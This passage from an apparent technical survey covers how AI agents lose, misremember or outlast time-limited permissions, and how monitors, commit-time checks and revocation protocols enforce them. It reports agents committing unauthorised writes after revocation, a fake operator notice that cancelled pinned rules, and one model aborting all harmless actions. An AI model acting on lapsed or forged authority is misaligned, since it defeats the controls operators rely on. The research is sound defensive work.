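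Results varied widely around the average. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 broke the rule in 59 percent of cases after compaction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 19 percent and GLM-5.1 in none. The type of rule mattered more. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for rules specific to one organisation, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for general safety norms, such as not deleting a production database, which models often follow without a reminder. A seven-day grant resembles the spending limit, because a model could not learn from its training that a write is acceptable on Monday but not on the following Thursday.

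Chen's further tests suggest that the lost text, and not the length of the conversation, caused most of the violations. GLM-5.1 never broke a visible rule in an uncompressed conversation of 5,900 tokens. It broke the rule in 60 percent of cases when Chen removed the rule from a summary, and in none when Chen put it back. Having one model write the summary and another act on it also changed the results:

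| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

These are violation rates on the five organisation-specific tasks, with 15 trials in each cell. GLM committed far fewer violations with its own summaries than with DeepSeek's, so a company that tests only the acting model could miss the problem. When the summary limit was cut from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88 to 23 percent, and the violation rate rose from 7 to 28 percent.

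The simplest remedy, which Chen calls pinning, is to keep the rule out of the summary and reinsert it word for word after every compaction. Pinning reduced violations to zero for all seven models in the main tests and added about 47 tokens. In a separate test, agents with pinned rules still completed 99 percent of permitted actions.

Pinning works for a rule that doesn't change. If the software pins "the agent may write to the database" and a manager later revokes the permission, the sentence will still return after every summary. The company could pin the general rule about grants and freezes, but a program would still have to supply the current state of each permission.

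### Prohibitions in long conversations

A model may also stop following a rule that is still in the conversation. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) reports 4,416 trials with 12 models. The agent investigated a fault in a web application and, on its second turn, read a policy with eight formatting rules. Three were requirements, such as including an incident number in every response, and five were prohibitions, such as not using bullet points. Between turns 5 and 25, the user asked for a detailed report, and a program checked the report against all eight rules.

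Mistral Large 3 showed the largest contrast between compliance with the ban and compliance with the requirements. Its compliance with the ban on bullet points fell from 73 percent at turn 5 to 33 percent at turn 16 and 20 percent at turn 25. It included the required incident number every time, and its compliance with the other two requirements never fell below 93 percent. A company that checked only the requirements, and not the ban, would have seen almost nothing wrong.

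However, the fall from 73 to 33 percent concerns only one rule in one model. At turn 16, Mistral's compliance with the other four prohibitions was between 77 and 100 percent. Gamage recorded results for each rule in only four models. Qwen 3.5 also used more bullet points over time, but it ended its responses with the required tag in less than half of the trials. Nemotron 3 Super's results went up and down, and Gemma 4 31B broke almost no rules throughout. Prohibitions can therefore weaken while requirements hold, but this does not happen in every model.

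Gamage's explanation is that the policy receives less of the model's attention as text accumulates. The study did not measure attention directly, and other explanations are possible. For example, a model that has already used bullet points may be copying its own earlier responses. Adding 20 long tool descriptions lowered Mistral's compliance at turn 5 from 73 to 50 percent, but at turn 16 compliance was slightly higher with the descriptions (43 percent) than without them (33 percent).

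The study used formatting rules because a program can check them exactly. Gamage notes that nobody has yet established whether bans on disclosing passwords or running code weaken at the same rate. Gamage recommends repeating prohibitions at regular intervals, but the experiment did not test this.

### Keeping a record of changing permissions

Chen and Gamage tested fixed rules, whereas EAL-Bench, a benchmark by Cerruti and colleagues, tests permissions that people grant, narrow, replace and revoke. One model, the writer, reads an organisation's messages in blocks and updates a memory after each block. Another model, the executor, receives a request and the memory, but not the messages. A hidden program replays the valid changes to determine the correct answer. Requests come in pairs that differ in one detail, so that one is authorised and the other is not.

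In one history, an approver lets a buyer spend up to $6,000 on lunches and coffee from a supplier, then narrows the permission to lunches. Later, a purchasing system lists the supplier under "lunches and reception refreshments". The writer copies this category into its record of the permission, and the executor places an unauthorised $6,000 order for refreshments.

The false-authority rate is the share of unauthorised requests that the memory wrongly shows as authorised. The table first gives this rate for structured memories that seven writers updated block by block. It then gives the share of unauthorised requests that executors carried out under three ways of writing the memory.

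| Domain | False-authority rate, block by block | Carried out, block by block | Carried out, written once from the full history | Carried out, rebuilt every three blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement | 25.9% | 26.6% | 1.5% | 5.6% |
| Cybersecurity | 10.5% | 10.5% | 0.6% | 6.6% |
| Finance | 45.4% | 45.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

In tests by Cerruti and colleagues, when a memory wrongly authorised an action, the executors carried it out in 386 of 390 trials (99.0 percent). When exact memories replaced the faulty ones, the executors carried out the same requests in only one of 390 trials. A more careful executor would therefore help little, because the faulty memory makes the action look legitimate.

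In procurement and finance, nearly all the failures began when someone without authority repeated an outdated permission and the writer changed the record to match. Cerruti and colleagues tested this with histories that differed only in the number of repetitions. The false-authority rate was 0.5 percent with no repetitions, 17.5 percent with two and 13.4 percent with four. Most cybersecurity failures occurred because the memory software rejected an update that was too long or badly formed, so the old permission stayed in force. In a smaller test with four writers, doubling the space for the memory cut unauthorised actions from 12.5 to 1.6 percent.

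Rebuilding the memory from the full record every three blocks lowered unauthorised actions in every domain, with little or no loss of legitimate ones, but the writer had to read between 1.2 and 3 times as much text. In a single run on the longer procurement histories, 2.5 percent of unauthorised requests succeeded when the rebuild came at the last block, compared with 48.1 percent when two ordinary updates followed it. The misleading repetitions came in those last two blocks, which explains the difference. A company could rebuild the memory just before each risky action instead of on a schedule, but each rebuild takes longer as the history grows.

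Cerruti and colleagues also tried a design much like TRAC's, in which the model only extracted changes from each block and a program worked out the resulting permissions. The program reproduced every permission exactly when it was given the correct changes. With the model's extracts, it reduced unauthorised actions from 23.4 to 9.3 percent, but legitimate actions also fell, from 93.0 to 68.6 percent. Across 12,755 events, the models missed 2,959 changes to permissions and invented 49 events. Recognising a change of permission among office messages is evidently much harder than recognising that an agent has picked up a knife.

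*When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a related fault in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and language model. The memory system kept a claim but dropped the source's limits on how the claim could be used, so a colleague's suggestion could later be mistaken for a manager's instruction.

### Which models the studies covered

| Study | Models |
|---|---|
| Alamdari and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 7B |
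| Gamage | Claude 3 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, Kimi K2.5, Nemotron 3 Super, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5, Mistral Large 3 |
| Chen | Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GLM-5.1, GPT-5.4-mini, Kimi-K2.5, Qwen3.6-27B |
| Cerruti and colleagues | Writers: Nemotron 3 Ultra, Kimi K2.6, GLM 5.2, Grok 4.3, Qwen-Plus, Inkling, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Main executors: GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek V4 Pro |

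The tests of memory include models from 2026, but most of the models that labelled events and judged histories for TRAC are much older. None of the four studies includes the strongest models available in December 2026, so their error rates may overstate how often the best current models fail. The theorem requires a perfect labeller regardless of which model is used.

### Which events should come from trusted systems

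Checking the maintenance agent's rule doesn't require a language model if other systems supply the events. The system where managers approve access can send each grant and revocation, the release calendar can send the start and end of each freeze, and the database gateway can report each write. A labeller is then needed only for facts that appear only in text, such as whether a customer agreed to a refund in a chat.

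The agent's own account of its decisions is a poor source for permission grants. In one EAL-Bench experiment, the writer was given added lines that logged the executor's decisions. It created 171 permission records that cited only those lines, compared with 4 when the added lines contained no decisions. In one case, the executor had referred an unauthorised $5,700 coffee order to a human, and the writer turned the log entry about the referral into a permission for that order.

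Checking who sent a message is not enough to separate valid permissions from false ones. Cerruti and colleagues tried deleting every record that cited anyone without the power to grant permission. Unauthorised actions fell from 23.5 to 7.3 percent, but legitimate actions also fell, from 93.1 to 53.2 percent, because many valid records also cited a colleague who lacked that power. Some false permissions survived because they cited a real approver's message but misstated it or ignored a later revocation.

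Messages can also carry a false sender. When Chen inserted a fake operator notice that cancelled the pinned rules, violations rose from 0 to 17 percent. Labelling the rules as impossible to override in conversation reduced the rate only to 10 percent. Chen concludes that real changes of authority need a separate channel that text in the conversation cannot imitate.

Some revocations never reach a trusted system, such as when a manager mentions in an email that a project is over. A language model that reads these messages could be useful if it is allowed to suspend permissions but never grant them. A mistake would then delay the agent until a manager confirmed the permission, but could not give the agent new authority.

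### What a monitor can conclude from incomplete records

Even trusted systems lose messages. Suppose the monitor receives every write and no invented events, but may miss some grants or revocations. Whether its verdicts under the rule "¬*r* since *g*" are reliable depends on which events are missing:

| Events that may be missing | Verdict "lawful" | Verdict "violation" |
|---|---|---|
| Revocations | May be wrong | Correct |
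| Grants | Correct | May be wrong |
| Both | May be wrong | May be wrong |

If only grants can go missing, every write the monitor accepts has an unrevoked grant behind it, and the worst outcome is a false alarm. The monitor may accept unlawful writes if revocations can go missing, so a company with limited money for reliable delivery should spend it first on revocations and the starts of freezes.

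A monitor can do better if the gaps in its records are identified. It can consider every history consistent with the surviving records and give a verdict only when all of them lead to the same one. Suppose a manager issues a grant on day 2, the records for day 4 are lost, and no further grants or revocations arrive. The monitor can't judge a write on day 5, because someone may have revoked the grant on day 4. A write on day 11 is certainly a violation, since even a grant from the missing day would have expired by then.

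The approval system can number its events so that missing ones can be detected. If event 43 arrives right after event 41, the monitor can request event 42. Numbering alone doesn't reveal the loss of the latest event until another event arrives, so the approval system also has to send its current number at regular intervals. Between those messages, the monitor can't distinguish a missing revocation from no revocation.

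## Making a lapse take effect at the moment of action

Even with a complete record of grants and revocations, a monitor protects the database only if it can stop a write once the permission has lapsed. Some rules can't be enforced because the monitor can't prevent the event that breaks them. Other rules are enforceable in theory but fail in practice because the agent checks its permission and then acts minutes or days later.

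### What a monitor can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies monitors that track a program's steps and halt it when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor has only the run so far and can't predict the next step. Because the program might stop at any moment, the monitor can't allow a violation in the hope that a later step will repair it. It must also reject a bad run after finitely many steps. From these conditions, Schneider concluded that halting monitors can enforce only safety properties. The ban on unauthorised writes is a safety property. It resembles one of Schneider's examples, an access-control policy under which people add and remove rights while the program runs and the monitor rejects any operation that lacks the right it needs.

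A monitor still can't enforce some safety properties. Suppose nobody may wait more than 60 seconds for a resource. A monitor can detect the violation when the 61st second begins, but it can't stop time from passing. If the limit were 60 program steps, the monitor could enforce it, because halting the program would also stop the count.

Schneider's result also assumes that every relevant action passes through the monitor and that the program can't tamper with it. If the maintenance agent has another way into the database, such as an old administrator password, the monitor can't stop writes made that way, however correct its formula is.

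Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), described more powerful monitors called "edit automata", which can suppress a program's actions and insert others. The monitor holds back a series of actions while the program continues as if they had run, then releases them once the series satisfies the rule, much as a database holds the changes in a transaction until the transaction is complete.

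An editing monitor can enforce some duties that a halting monitor can't. For example, a halting monitor can't enforce "every write is eventually verified", because the agent could always verify later. An editing monitor can hold each write until the agent has verified it on a test copy and then release the write and the verification together, so an unverified write never reaches the live database.

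Ligatti and colleagues prove that this method works for "renewal" properties if the empty run is acceptable and a program can decide whether any given finite run is acceptable. An infinite run satisfies a renewal property exactly when infinitely many of its finite prefixes do. The duty to verify is a renewal property if one verification covers all outstanding writes, since each verification satisfies the rule again. It isn't one if two databases need separate verifications, because the agent could always write to one database before verifying the other. Some write would then be outstanding at every moment, and the monitor would hold everything back forever even though the agent eventually verifies each write.

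Many actions can't be held back while a monitor decides whether to allow them. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a program that sends an email and needs the reply before it can continue. The monitor can't simulate sending the email and decide later, because no reply will come until the email is sent.

"Every freeze is eventually lifted" is a renewal property, so in the theory of editing a monitor could enforce it by hiding the start of each freeze until the freeze had ended. Nobody would want this, and in practice the monitor can't control when managers announce freezes. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) therefore divides events into those a monitor can prevent and those it can only observe. It puts clock ticks in the second group, along with administrative actions such as assigning permissions, which most monitors can't block.

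| Event | Can the maintenance agent's monitor prevent it? |
|---|---|
| Write | Yes |
| Grant or revocation | No |
| Start or end of a freeze | No |
| Passing of a day | No |

Basin and colleagues prove that a monitor limited to halting the system can enforce a rule exactly when three conditions hold. Every violation must come from an event the monitor can prevent. A program must be able to decide whether a finite trace is the beginning of some acceptable run. The empty trace must also be acceptable.

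The ban on unauthorised writes meets all three conditions, because every violation is a write. The monitor can't prevent a revocation, but it doesn't need to, since a revocation breaks no rule by itself. "Every freeze is lifted within 14 days" fails the first condition, because the violation happens when time runs out. A deadline therefore makes it possible to monitor a restoration duty but still not to enforce it, so the company needs an alarm and someone to answer it. Deciding whether a rule is enforceable is PSPACE-complete for LTL formulas and EXPSPACE-complete for formulas with time limits.

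### The gap between check and use

On the morning of day 4, the maintenance agent asks whether it may write and is told yes. It spends an hour preparing the change. A manager announces the freeze, and the agent then submits the write, relying on the morning's answer. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use failure. Checking again just before the write shortens the gap but doesn't eliminate it, because the freeze could still begin between the second check and the write.

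*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) documents the same gap in two widely used AI agent frameworks. In the versions examined, LangChain's approval feature and OpenHands's development kit ran approved actions without rechecking the approval or the state of the outside world. The paper also collects 17 published security advisories about agent products. In five of them, an approval survived a change that should have ended it, such as someone rewriting a script after its approval. In the other 12, nothing had changed, but the product did something the approval had never covered. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern one product, so they don't show how common the problem is.

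The paper's solution, commit-time authorization, makes the check and the write a single indivisible operation, so that no revocation can come between them. The component that makes the change permanent has to establish five things at that moment:

1. There is a live grant. Someone with the authority to do so has approved this change, and the approval is still in force.
2. The premises are current. The facts on which the approval depended are still true, for example that the table is still at the version the manager looked at.
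3. The dependencies are complete. Anything that had to happen first, such as a backup, has happened.
4. The effect is exact. The target, operation and content of the write match what the manager approved.
5. The path is eligible. Nobody has cancelled or replaced the task, branch or subordinate agent through which the write arrives.

All five must be true of the same approval. Suppose a manager gives approval 3 for version 7 of a support ticket. Someone then edits the ticket, creating version 8. A manager gives approval 4 for version 8 and later revokes it.

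| | Approval 3 | Approval 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Still in force? | Yes | No |
| Given for the current version of the ticket? | No | Yes |

A program that looked for a live approval would find approval 3. If it then looked separately for an approval that matched version 8, it would find approval 4. Both results are correct, but no manager's current approval covers the change. The program has shown that each check has an approval that passes it, but it needed a single approval that passes every check. Commit-time authorization prevents this mistake by labelling each piece of evidence with the approval it belongs to and rejecting evidence that mixes approvals. Santos-Grueiro proved this property of the model in Lean, a proof-checking language. Such mixing occurred only in purpose-built test cases, not in any of the 17 advisories.

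Under the same rule, if Ana and Ben have both approved a write and Ana withdraws her approval, the agent may still make the write, provided Ben's approval passes all five checks by itself.

A single indivisible operation is hard to arrange when one service keeps the approvals and another keeps the data. In that case, the approval service issues a reservation that is valid for one exact write, can be used once and soon expires. The database consumes the reservation as part of the write. A revocation after the reservation has gone out doesn't cancel it, so the lapse takes effect slightly late. If the reservation lasts τ seconds and each service's clock is within ε seconds of the true time, the write can happen at most

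τ + 2ε

seconds after the approval service issues the reservation. With a ten-second reservation and clocks accurate to a hundredth of a second, a revoked permission could remain usable for up to 10.02 seconds.

In a test with separate approval and ticket services, checking only the ticket's version allowed every write whose approval had been revoked. Reading the approval again before writing stopped writes whose approval had already been revoked, but allowed every write whose approval was revoked after the second reading. The reservation stopped both kinds. Each combination of defence and case had the same outcome in all 15 runs, as one would expect of a mechanism that doesn't depend on the model's choices.

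### What models do when nobody stops them

Santos-Grueiro tested whether five models would stop by themselves when their permission lapsed. Each of the 18 tasks ended in a lasting change to a service, which the instructions allowed only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions. In some runs the agent received no signal, in others a factual notice, and in others a tool for looking up the current status. The table shows how often each model completed the task without authority when nothing blocked it.

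| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool | Runs in which the model used the status tool after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 6 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 34 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 12 of 36 |

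Fable has smaller totals because its provider's safety filter refused some of the requests.

The first column makes the models look more careless than they were. In 22 of the 36 runs without a signal, none of the agent's tools could have revealed the change, so any agent that finished the task would have acted without authority. In the other 14, rereading the data would have revealed it, but GPT still went ahead in eight, Sonnet in nine and Gemma in 13. The notice worked well for the three stronger models. In 12 of Qwen's 15 failures, it came too late because Qwen had sent the write in the same message as the preparation step. Only GPT benefited much from the status tool, since the others seldom used it.

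Timely notices are therefore worth sending, but a revocation can always arrive after the agent's last chance to read about it. In a further test, agents on OpenHands fixed a bug and published the result. Without a check on the grant, GPT, Fable and Sonnet published to production in all 12 runs in which the owner had silently revoked permission. Every one of those fixes passed its tests, so ordinary measures of success don't reveal the problem. With the check, no agent published to production in any of the 12 runs. In 11 of them, the agent instead published to a staging area for which it had a separate grant, as its instructions suggested. A refusal needn't end the work if the company has approved an alternative in advance.

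### Permissions that end when a subtask ends

A permission can stop being needed before it expires or is revoked. If the maintenance agent needs access to a second database for one repair, it no longer needs that access afterward, but someone may forget to revoke it.

*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents Portico, a monitor that automatically withdraws such permissions from coding agents. In the paper's main example, an agent has to add a timeout setting to one file and carry it through to a second. A written contract for the task gives the agent access to the first file at the start and lists the second as available on request. When the agent asks for the second file, Portico issues a temporary handle, a reference that the agent must present with each read or write. Once the tests pass, Portico removes the handle from the agent's list of tools and rejects any later attempt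 to use it. The agent may still remember the file's name, but it cannot use the name alone to access the file.

Portico closes the handle when a trusted event occurs, such as a passing test that the monitor launched or a signal from the workflow software. It ignores the agent's statement that a subtask is complete. The agent can't regain the permission by asking again, since a new grant requires a new trusted event.

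For comparison, a second system issued the same permissions at the same points but never withdrew them. Both systems did equally well on the tasks. After the subtasks closed, Portico rejected all 10 attempts to reuse a permission, while the comparison system allowed all 10. In a separate scripted check, Portico blocked all six outdated writes and the comparison system let all six through. These results follow almost directly from the design, because a system that never withdraws a permission won't reject attempts to reuse it. The results show that withdrawal works and didn't reduce task success in these tests, but they don't measure how often an agent would misuse an old permission if left alone.

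Another version blocked the same actions as Portico but kept all the options visible to the agent. No forbidden action went through in either version, but over four tasks the agent made 84 blocked attempts when it could see every option, compared with 67 under Portico. Hiding a lapsed permission as well as disabling it may therefore reduce wasted attempts, although four tasks are a small sample.

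The agent itself can also change while its grant stays the same. In *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) consider agents that acquire tools, memories and skills during an assignment. In their scheme, each grant lists the kinds of change after which it remains valid and sets a ceiling on what the agent may ever do under it. If the maintenance agent gains a network tool on day 6 and its grant doesn't allow new tools, the monitor suspends the grant, even if the manager would have expected the agent's next write. Zhang and Zhang prove that authority can't rise above the ceiling if the monitor controls every relevant action and correctly bounds its effects, but they report no experiments.

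### Approvals that go out of date gradually

Some permissions depend on a measurement. Suppose the maintenance agent may begin a large write only while the load on the database is below 80 percent. A language model reviews the request and correctly approves it at a load of 60 percent, but the load may rise above the limit before the write starts, and the approval would then be wrong by the time the agent uses it.

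Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, estimate how long such an approval stays valid. The estimate divides the distance to the limit by the speed of recent changes:

δ = min(δ_max, max(*m*, 0) / max(*v*, ε))

Here *m* is the margin, the distance between the current value and the limit, and *v* is the average size of recent changes. The constant δ_max caps the result, and ε is a small positive number that keeps the formula from dividing by zero when nothing has changed lately. After each step, the program updates the average with

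*v* = 0.1 × (size of the latest change) + 0.9 × (previous *v*)

At a load of 60 percent, the margin is 20 percentage points. If the load has been changing by 2.5 points a minute, the approval is valid for 20 / 2.5 = 8 minutes, assuming the cap is higher. At 5 points a minute, it is valid for only four. An approval older than that triggers a fallback, such as waiting. The approval's age counts from when the system measured the load, not when the model answered, so a slow review uses up part of the time.

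Shraga and colleagues tested the method in five simulated systems that adjust themselves as conditions change. For each method, the table shows what share of the approvals it let through were correct when given but wrong eight simulation steps later.

| Simulated system | No limit on age | With the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Network of connected devices | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| Tuning of cloud resources | 24.7% | 0.0% |
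| Online marketplace that repairs itself | 13.8% | 1.8% |
| Object detection in images | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| Assigning jobs to servers | 3.4% | 0.6% |

A method could get low numbers here just by rejecting nearly everything. Shraga and colleagues report the effect on performance only for the network simulation, where the average reward was −960 with or without the formula. A fixed age limit for all approvals lowered the reward to −1200, and a version of the formula that used the margin but ignored recent changes lowered it to −1050.

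This experiment used an exact checking program to approve actions, which separated the effect of delay from reviewer mistakes. When four language models reviewed actions in the network simulation, between 11.5 and 36.8 percent of their approvals were wrong eight steps later. Some of those may have been wrong from the start, and the study didn't test the formula on the models' approvals.

The formula suits conditions that change gradually, such as load or the market volatility in Shajari's trading example. It doesn't help with revocations and freezes, because a valid grant's recent history doesn't predict that a manager will revoke it in the next minute. For these, the monitor has to look up the grant at the moment of the write.

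### Revoking work that the agent has already sent elsewhere

By the time a manager revokes the maintenance agent's permission on day 12, the agent may have given part of the job to a helper, scheduled another part for the night and left a message in a queue. Blocking the agent's own writes doesn't stop any of these. A record of the grants determines who keeps access, but the company also has to find the work the agent set up under the old permission.

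*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) begins with a case in which an agent's work can continue despite all the usual signs of a shutdown. The agent has placed a message in a queue and reserved a change with an outside provider. The controller then cancels the task and gets a confirmation, revokes the agent's access token, and sees the agent's process exit. But the message is still in the queue, and a remote worker can pick it up and complete the reserved change.

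Shutting down everything the agent ever contacted would also be wrong. The remote worker may be doing other work under a second manager's authority, and that work should continue. Zhu and Wang therefore trace each piece of work to its "root", the original grant that authorises it, and revoke one root at a time:

1. A central ledger records the revocation. From then on, nobody can issue new permissions under the old grant.
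2. The coordinator fixes a list of every service that the agent's work may have reached.
3. Each service installs a fence, a check at the point where it accepts changes, which rejects anything that still relies on the old grant.
4. Each service accounts for the tasks, tokens, timers, queued messages and reservations that depended on the old grant. It ends them, shows that it accepted them before its fence went up, or moves them to another grant that is sufficient without the old one.
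5. The coordinator matches every message that one service sent with a record of what became of it at the other.

The fifth step is necessary because two services can each report truthfully that they have nothing left while a message is travelling between them.

Under this procedure, the agent's outstanding work on day 12 would end up as follows:

| Work at the time of the revocation | What happens to it |
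|---|---|
| A write that the database has not accepted before its fence goes up | The database rejects it |
| A write that the database accepted before its fence went up | It may finish, and the database records it |
| A job scheduled for tonight | The scheduler cancels it |
| A helper's task that a second manager has independently authorised | It may continue after the system formally moves it to the second grant |
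| A message on its way to another service | Revocation isn't complete until the coordinator knows what became of it |
| A write from last week | It stays in the database |

A service may accept a write after the ledger records the revocation but before the service's fence is up. Zhu and Wang allow this as long as the service has an exact record of the write. Revocation therefore begins when the ledger records it and takes effect at each service a little later. It is complete only when all the fences are in place and all the work and messages are accounted for.

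A separate verifier then checks the evidence and returns one of three results. "Quiescent" means that the old grant can't cause any further change at the listed services. "Not quiescent" means that some live work remains. "Indeterminate" means that evidence is missing, for instance because a service hasn't replied. Waiting longer never turns "indeterminate" into "quiescent", and a service that offers no way to query, fence or expire its work can never support a "quiescent" result. A company that wants to be able to revoke an agent's work should check whether a service offers any of these controls before letting the agent use it.

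All 17 of Zhu and Wang's test cases had the specified outcome. Cancelling a task without a fence let a late change through in both cases, and recording the revocation without a fence also let one through. With a fence, the services rejected late changes even after a restart. The tests used simulated services, so they support the logic of the procedure but give little idea of how many real providers could follow it.

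### What enforcement costs

An exact check sometimes blocks work that nobody would object to. Some of the tests of commit-time authorization tied each approval to the version number of a whole ticket, so an edit to a field the agent had never read invalidated the approval. This caused four refusals for Qwen and three for each of the other models. Under the same rule, when 16 workers with valid approvals tried to change one record at once, only one succeeded, because its write changed the version number and invalidated the other 15 approvals. Tying approvals to the facts that matter for each change avoids many of these refusals, and in another test it preserved all nine harmless writes that a cruder counter would have blocked. But someone has to decide which facts matter, and leaving one out lets through writes that the manager wouldn't have approved.

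Leaving the decision to the model can block even more legitimate work. In a separate experiment by Santos-Grueiro, models received a proposed action along with the result of a validity check and had to commit it or abort, with no chance to look anything up. Qwen committed 207 of the 215 actions the check had marked invalid. GPT committed only four of them, but it also aborted all 54 harmless actions, saying it needed to check again.

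The delay is usually small. Commit-time authorization added less than a millisecond on average to a process that took about 50 milliseconds. For a similar system, *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) reports a median of 2.24 milliseconds per decision and a 95th percentile of 9.61 milliseconds, though the system's developer took these measurements on a single computer. Such delays are negligible for an agent that spends several seconds composing each action. The system also rejected all 50,000 attempts to act under an outdated version of the policy.

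A short reservation limits how long a revoked permission stays usable, but it may expire before an honest agent can use it. With 16 workers sharing one client program, almost no write finished within a 100-millisecond reservation, because workers typically waited 342 milliseconds between receiving a reservation and using it. Giving each worker its own program cut the wait to about 21 milliseconds, and more than 95 percent of writes to separate records then finished in time.

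Outages probably hurt a company more than milliseconds of delay. If the monitor can't reach the approval service, it has to either refuse every write or risk accepting one without permission. Refusing is safer for the data, but then a fault in the approval service stops a repair that a manager approved an hour ago. The company could let the monitor rely on its last known record for a few minutes, though revocations may take effect that much later.

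The hardest case is an action that is half done when the permission lapses, such as the large write that starts on day 3 and is still running when the freeze begins on day 4. "No write may be in progress during a freeze" is unenforceable by the standard of Basin and colleagues, because the start of the freeze is what breaks the rule, and the monitor can't prevent it. The company has to choose a rule that the monitor can enforce:

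- The agent makes the change in small batches, and the monitor refuses any batch that would start during a freeze. The write stops soon after the freeze begins, but the database may be left with some records updated and others not.
- The agent makes the whole change in one transaction, and the database checks the permission when the transaction commits. If a freeze has begun, the database discards everything. The data stay consistent, but a day's work is lost.
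- A write that started lawfully may finish. Nothing is lost or left half done, but the live system changes during the freeze.

Batches work best if each one leaves the database in a usable state. Otherwise someone has to finish or reverse the change, and reversing it is also a write, which the freeze forbids. If a company wants its agent to clean up after an interruption, it has to give the agent a separate permission in advance, unaffected by the freeze and limited to restoring the records the agent has just changed. This permission can't undo an email that the agent has already sent or a payment that has left the account. For those actions, the check has to come immediately beforehand, and each action should risk no more than the company can bear to lose if a revocation arrives a second too late.

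## Policies trained by reinforcement learning

A monitor protects the database by refusing forbidden actions, but it doesn't teach the agent to work well under the rule. An agent that hasn't learned to plan around freezes may start jobs it can't finish or keep proposing the same forbidden write. Reinforcement learning is one way to teach the agent, which learns by trial and error, usually in a simulation, while a program gives it a numerical reward after each step. Training produces a policy, which maps what the agent observes to an action or to a probability for each action.

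Researchers apply temporal rules to policies in three ways. They turn the rule into rewards and penalties, add a shield that blocks actions that would make the rule impossible to keep, or give the policy the rule's formula as an input. Most experiments use simulated robots, and the rules govern which areas a robot may enter and when.

### A zone that closes and reopens

Suppose a delivery robot has to travel from A to B through a zone of five cells that sometimes closes for cleaning. At each step it moves one cell or stays where it is. It must not be in the zone while the zone is closed.

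| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Zone | Zone | Zone | Zone | Zone | Goal |

If the robot observes only its own cell, A looks the same whether the zone is open or closed, so the policy must treat both cases alike. Suppose a delivery earns 10 points, crossing a closed zone incurs a 15-point penalty, and the zone is open at the start of half the trips. This example assumes for now that the zone doesn't close during a crossing.

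| Policy at A | Average points per trip |
|---|---|
| Always go | 10 − 15/2 = 2.5 |
| Never go | 0 |
| Go if the zone is open, otherwise wait | 10, minus any cost of waiting |

The last policy is the best, but a robot that observes only its cell can't follow it. Training would teach this robot to drive through the zone even when it is closed, because "always go" averages 2.5 points and staying at A earns none. Doubling the penalty to 30 lowers the average for "always go" to −5, so the robot would learn never to leave A. Changing the size of the penalty would not teach it to wait for the reopening. The solution is to let the policy observe the monitor's state ("open" or "closed") as well as the robot's cell.

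### Turning the rule into a reward

*Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) describes how an authority can use extra rewards to train an agent to follow a rule. The agent and the authority may track different facts about the same world. For example, a robot might sense its position and battery level, while the authority tracks the cleaning schedule. The authority writes the rule in a temporal logic on finite traces, a program compiles the rule into an automaton, and the automaton's state determines the extra rewards. The paper shows that under general conditions the agent can learn to follow the rule "as much as possible", but this does not guarantee that the agent will never break the rule.

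Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, penalise violations instead of rewarding compliance. This suits permissions, since an agent should lose nothing by not using one. Their method also covers exceptions and duties that arise after a breach.

Choosing the size of the penalty is difficult. Suppose the robot loses one point for each step it waits, and the zone will reopen in eight steps. Waiting leaves it with 2 of its 10 points. With a penalty of 5, crossing at once leaves it with 5, so it learns to break the rule. A penalty of 9 would make it wait out this closure, but not one that lasts ten steps. According to a summary on AIhub, these bolts needed tuning by trial and error, and retraining whenever a norm changed. They also could not guarantee that the best-scoring policy would have the fewest violations.

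*Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, by the same three researchers, addresses these problems by making each norm a separate objective and ranking the objectives. If compliance ranks above reward, the learner compares rewards only between equally compliant actions, so a penalty of 1 works as well as a penalty of 1,000. Neufeld had already used such a ranking in a version of the game Pac-Man. During training, a theorem prover worked out which actions the norms prohibited, and punishing the learner for taking them was effective whatever the size of the punishment.

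### Why a filter must look more than one step ahead

Penalties only influence what a policy learns, whereas a shield stops the policy from making mistakes once it is in use. Alshiekh and colleagues brought shields to reinforcement learning in 2018, building them from LTL rules and a simplified model of the environment. A shield can also operate during training, so that the agent doesn't break the rules while it learns.

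The simplest filter blocks any action that would break the rule at the next step. This isn't enough if the zone can close while the robot is inside. Suppose a bell rings two steps before each closure, and the robot leaves A at step 0.

| Step | Robot's cell | Zone | Result of the one-step check |
|---|---|---|---|
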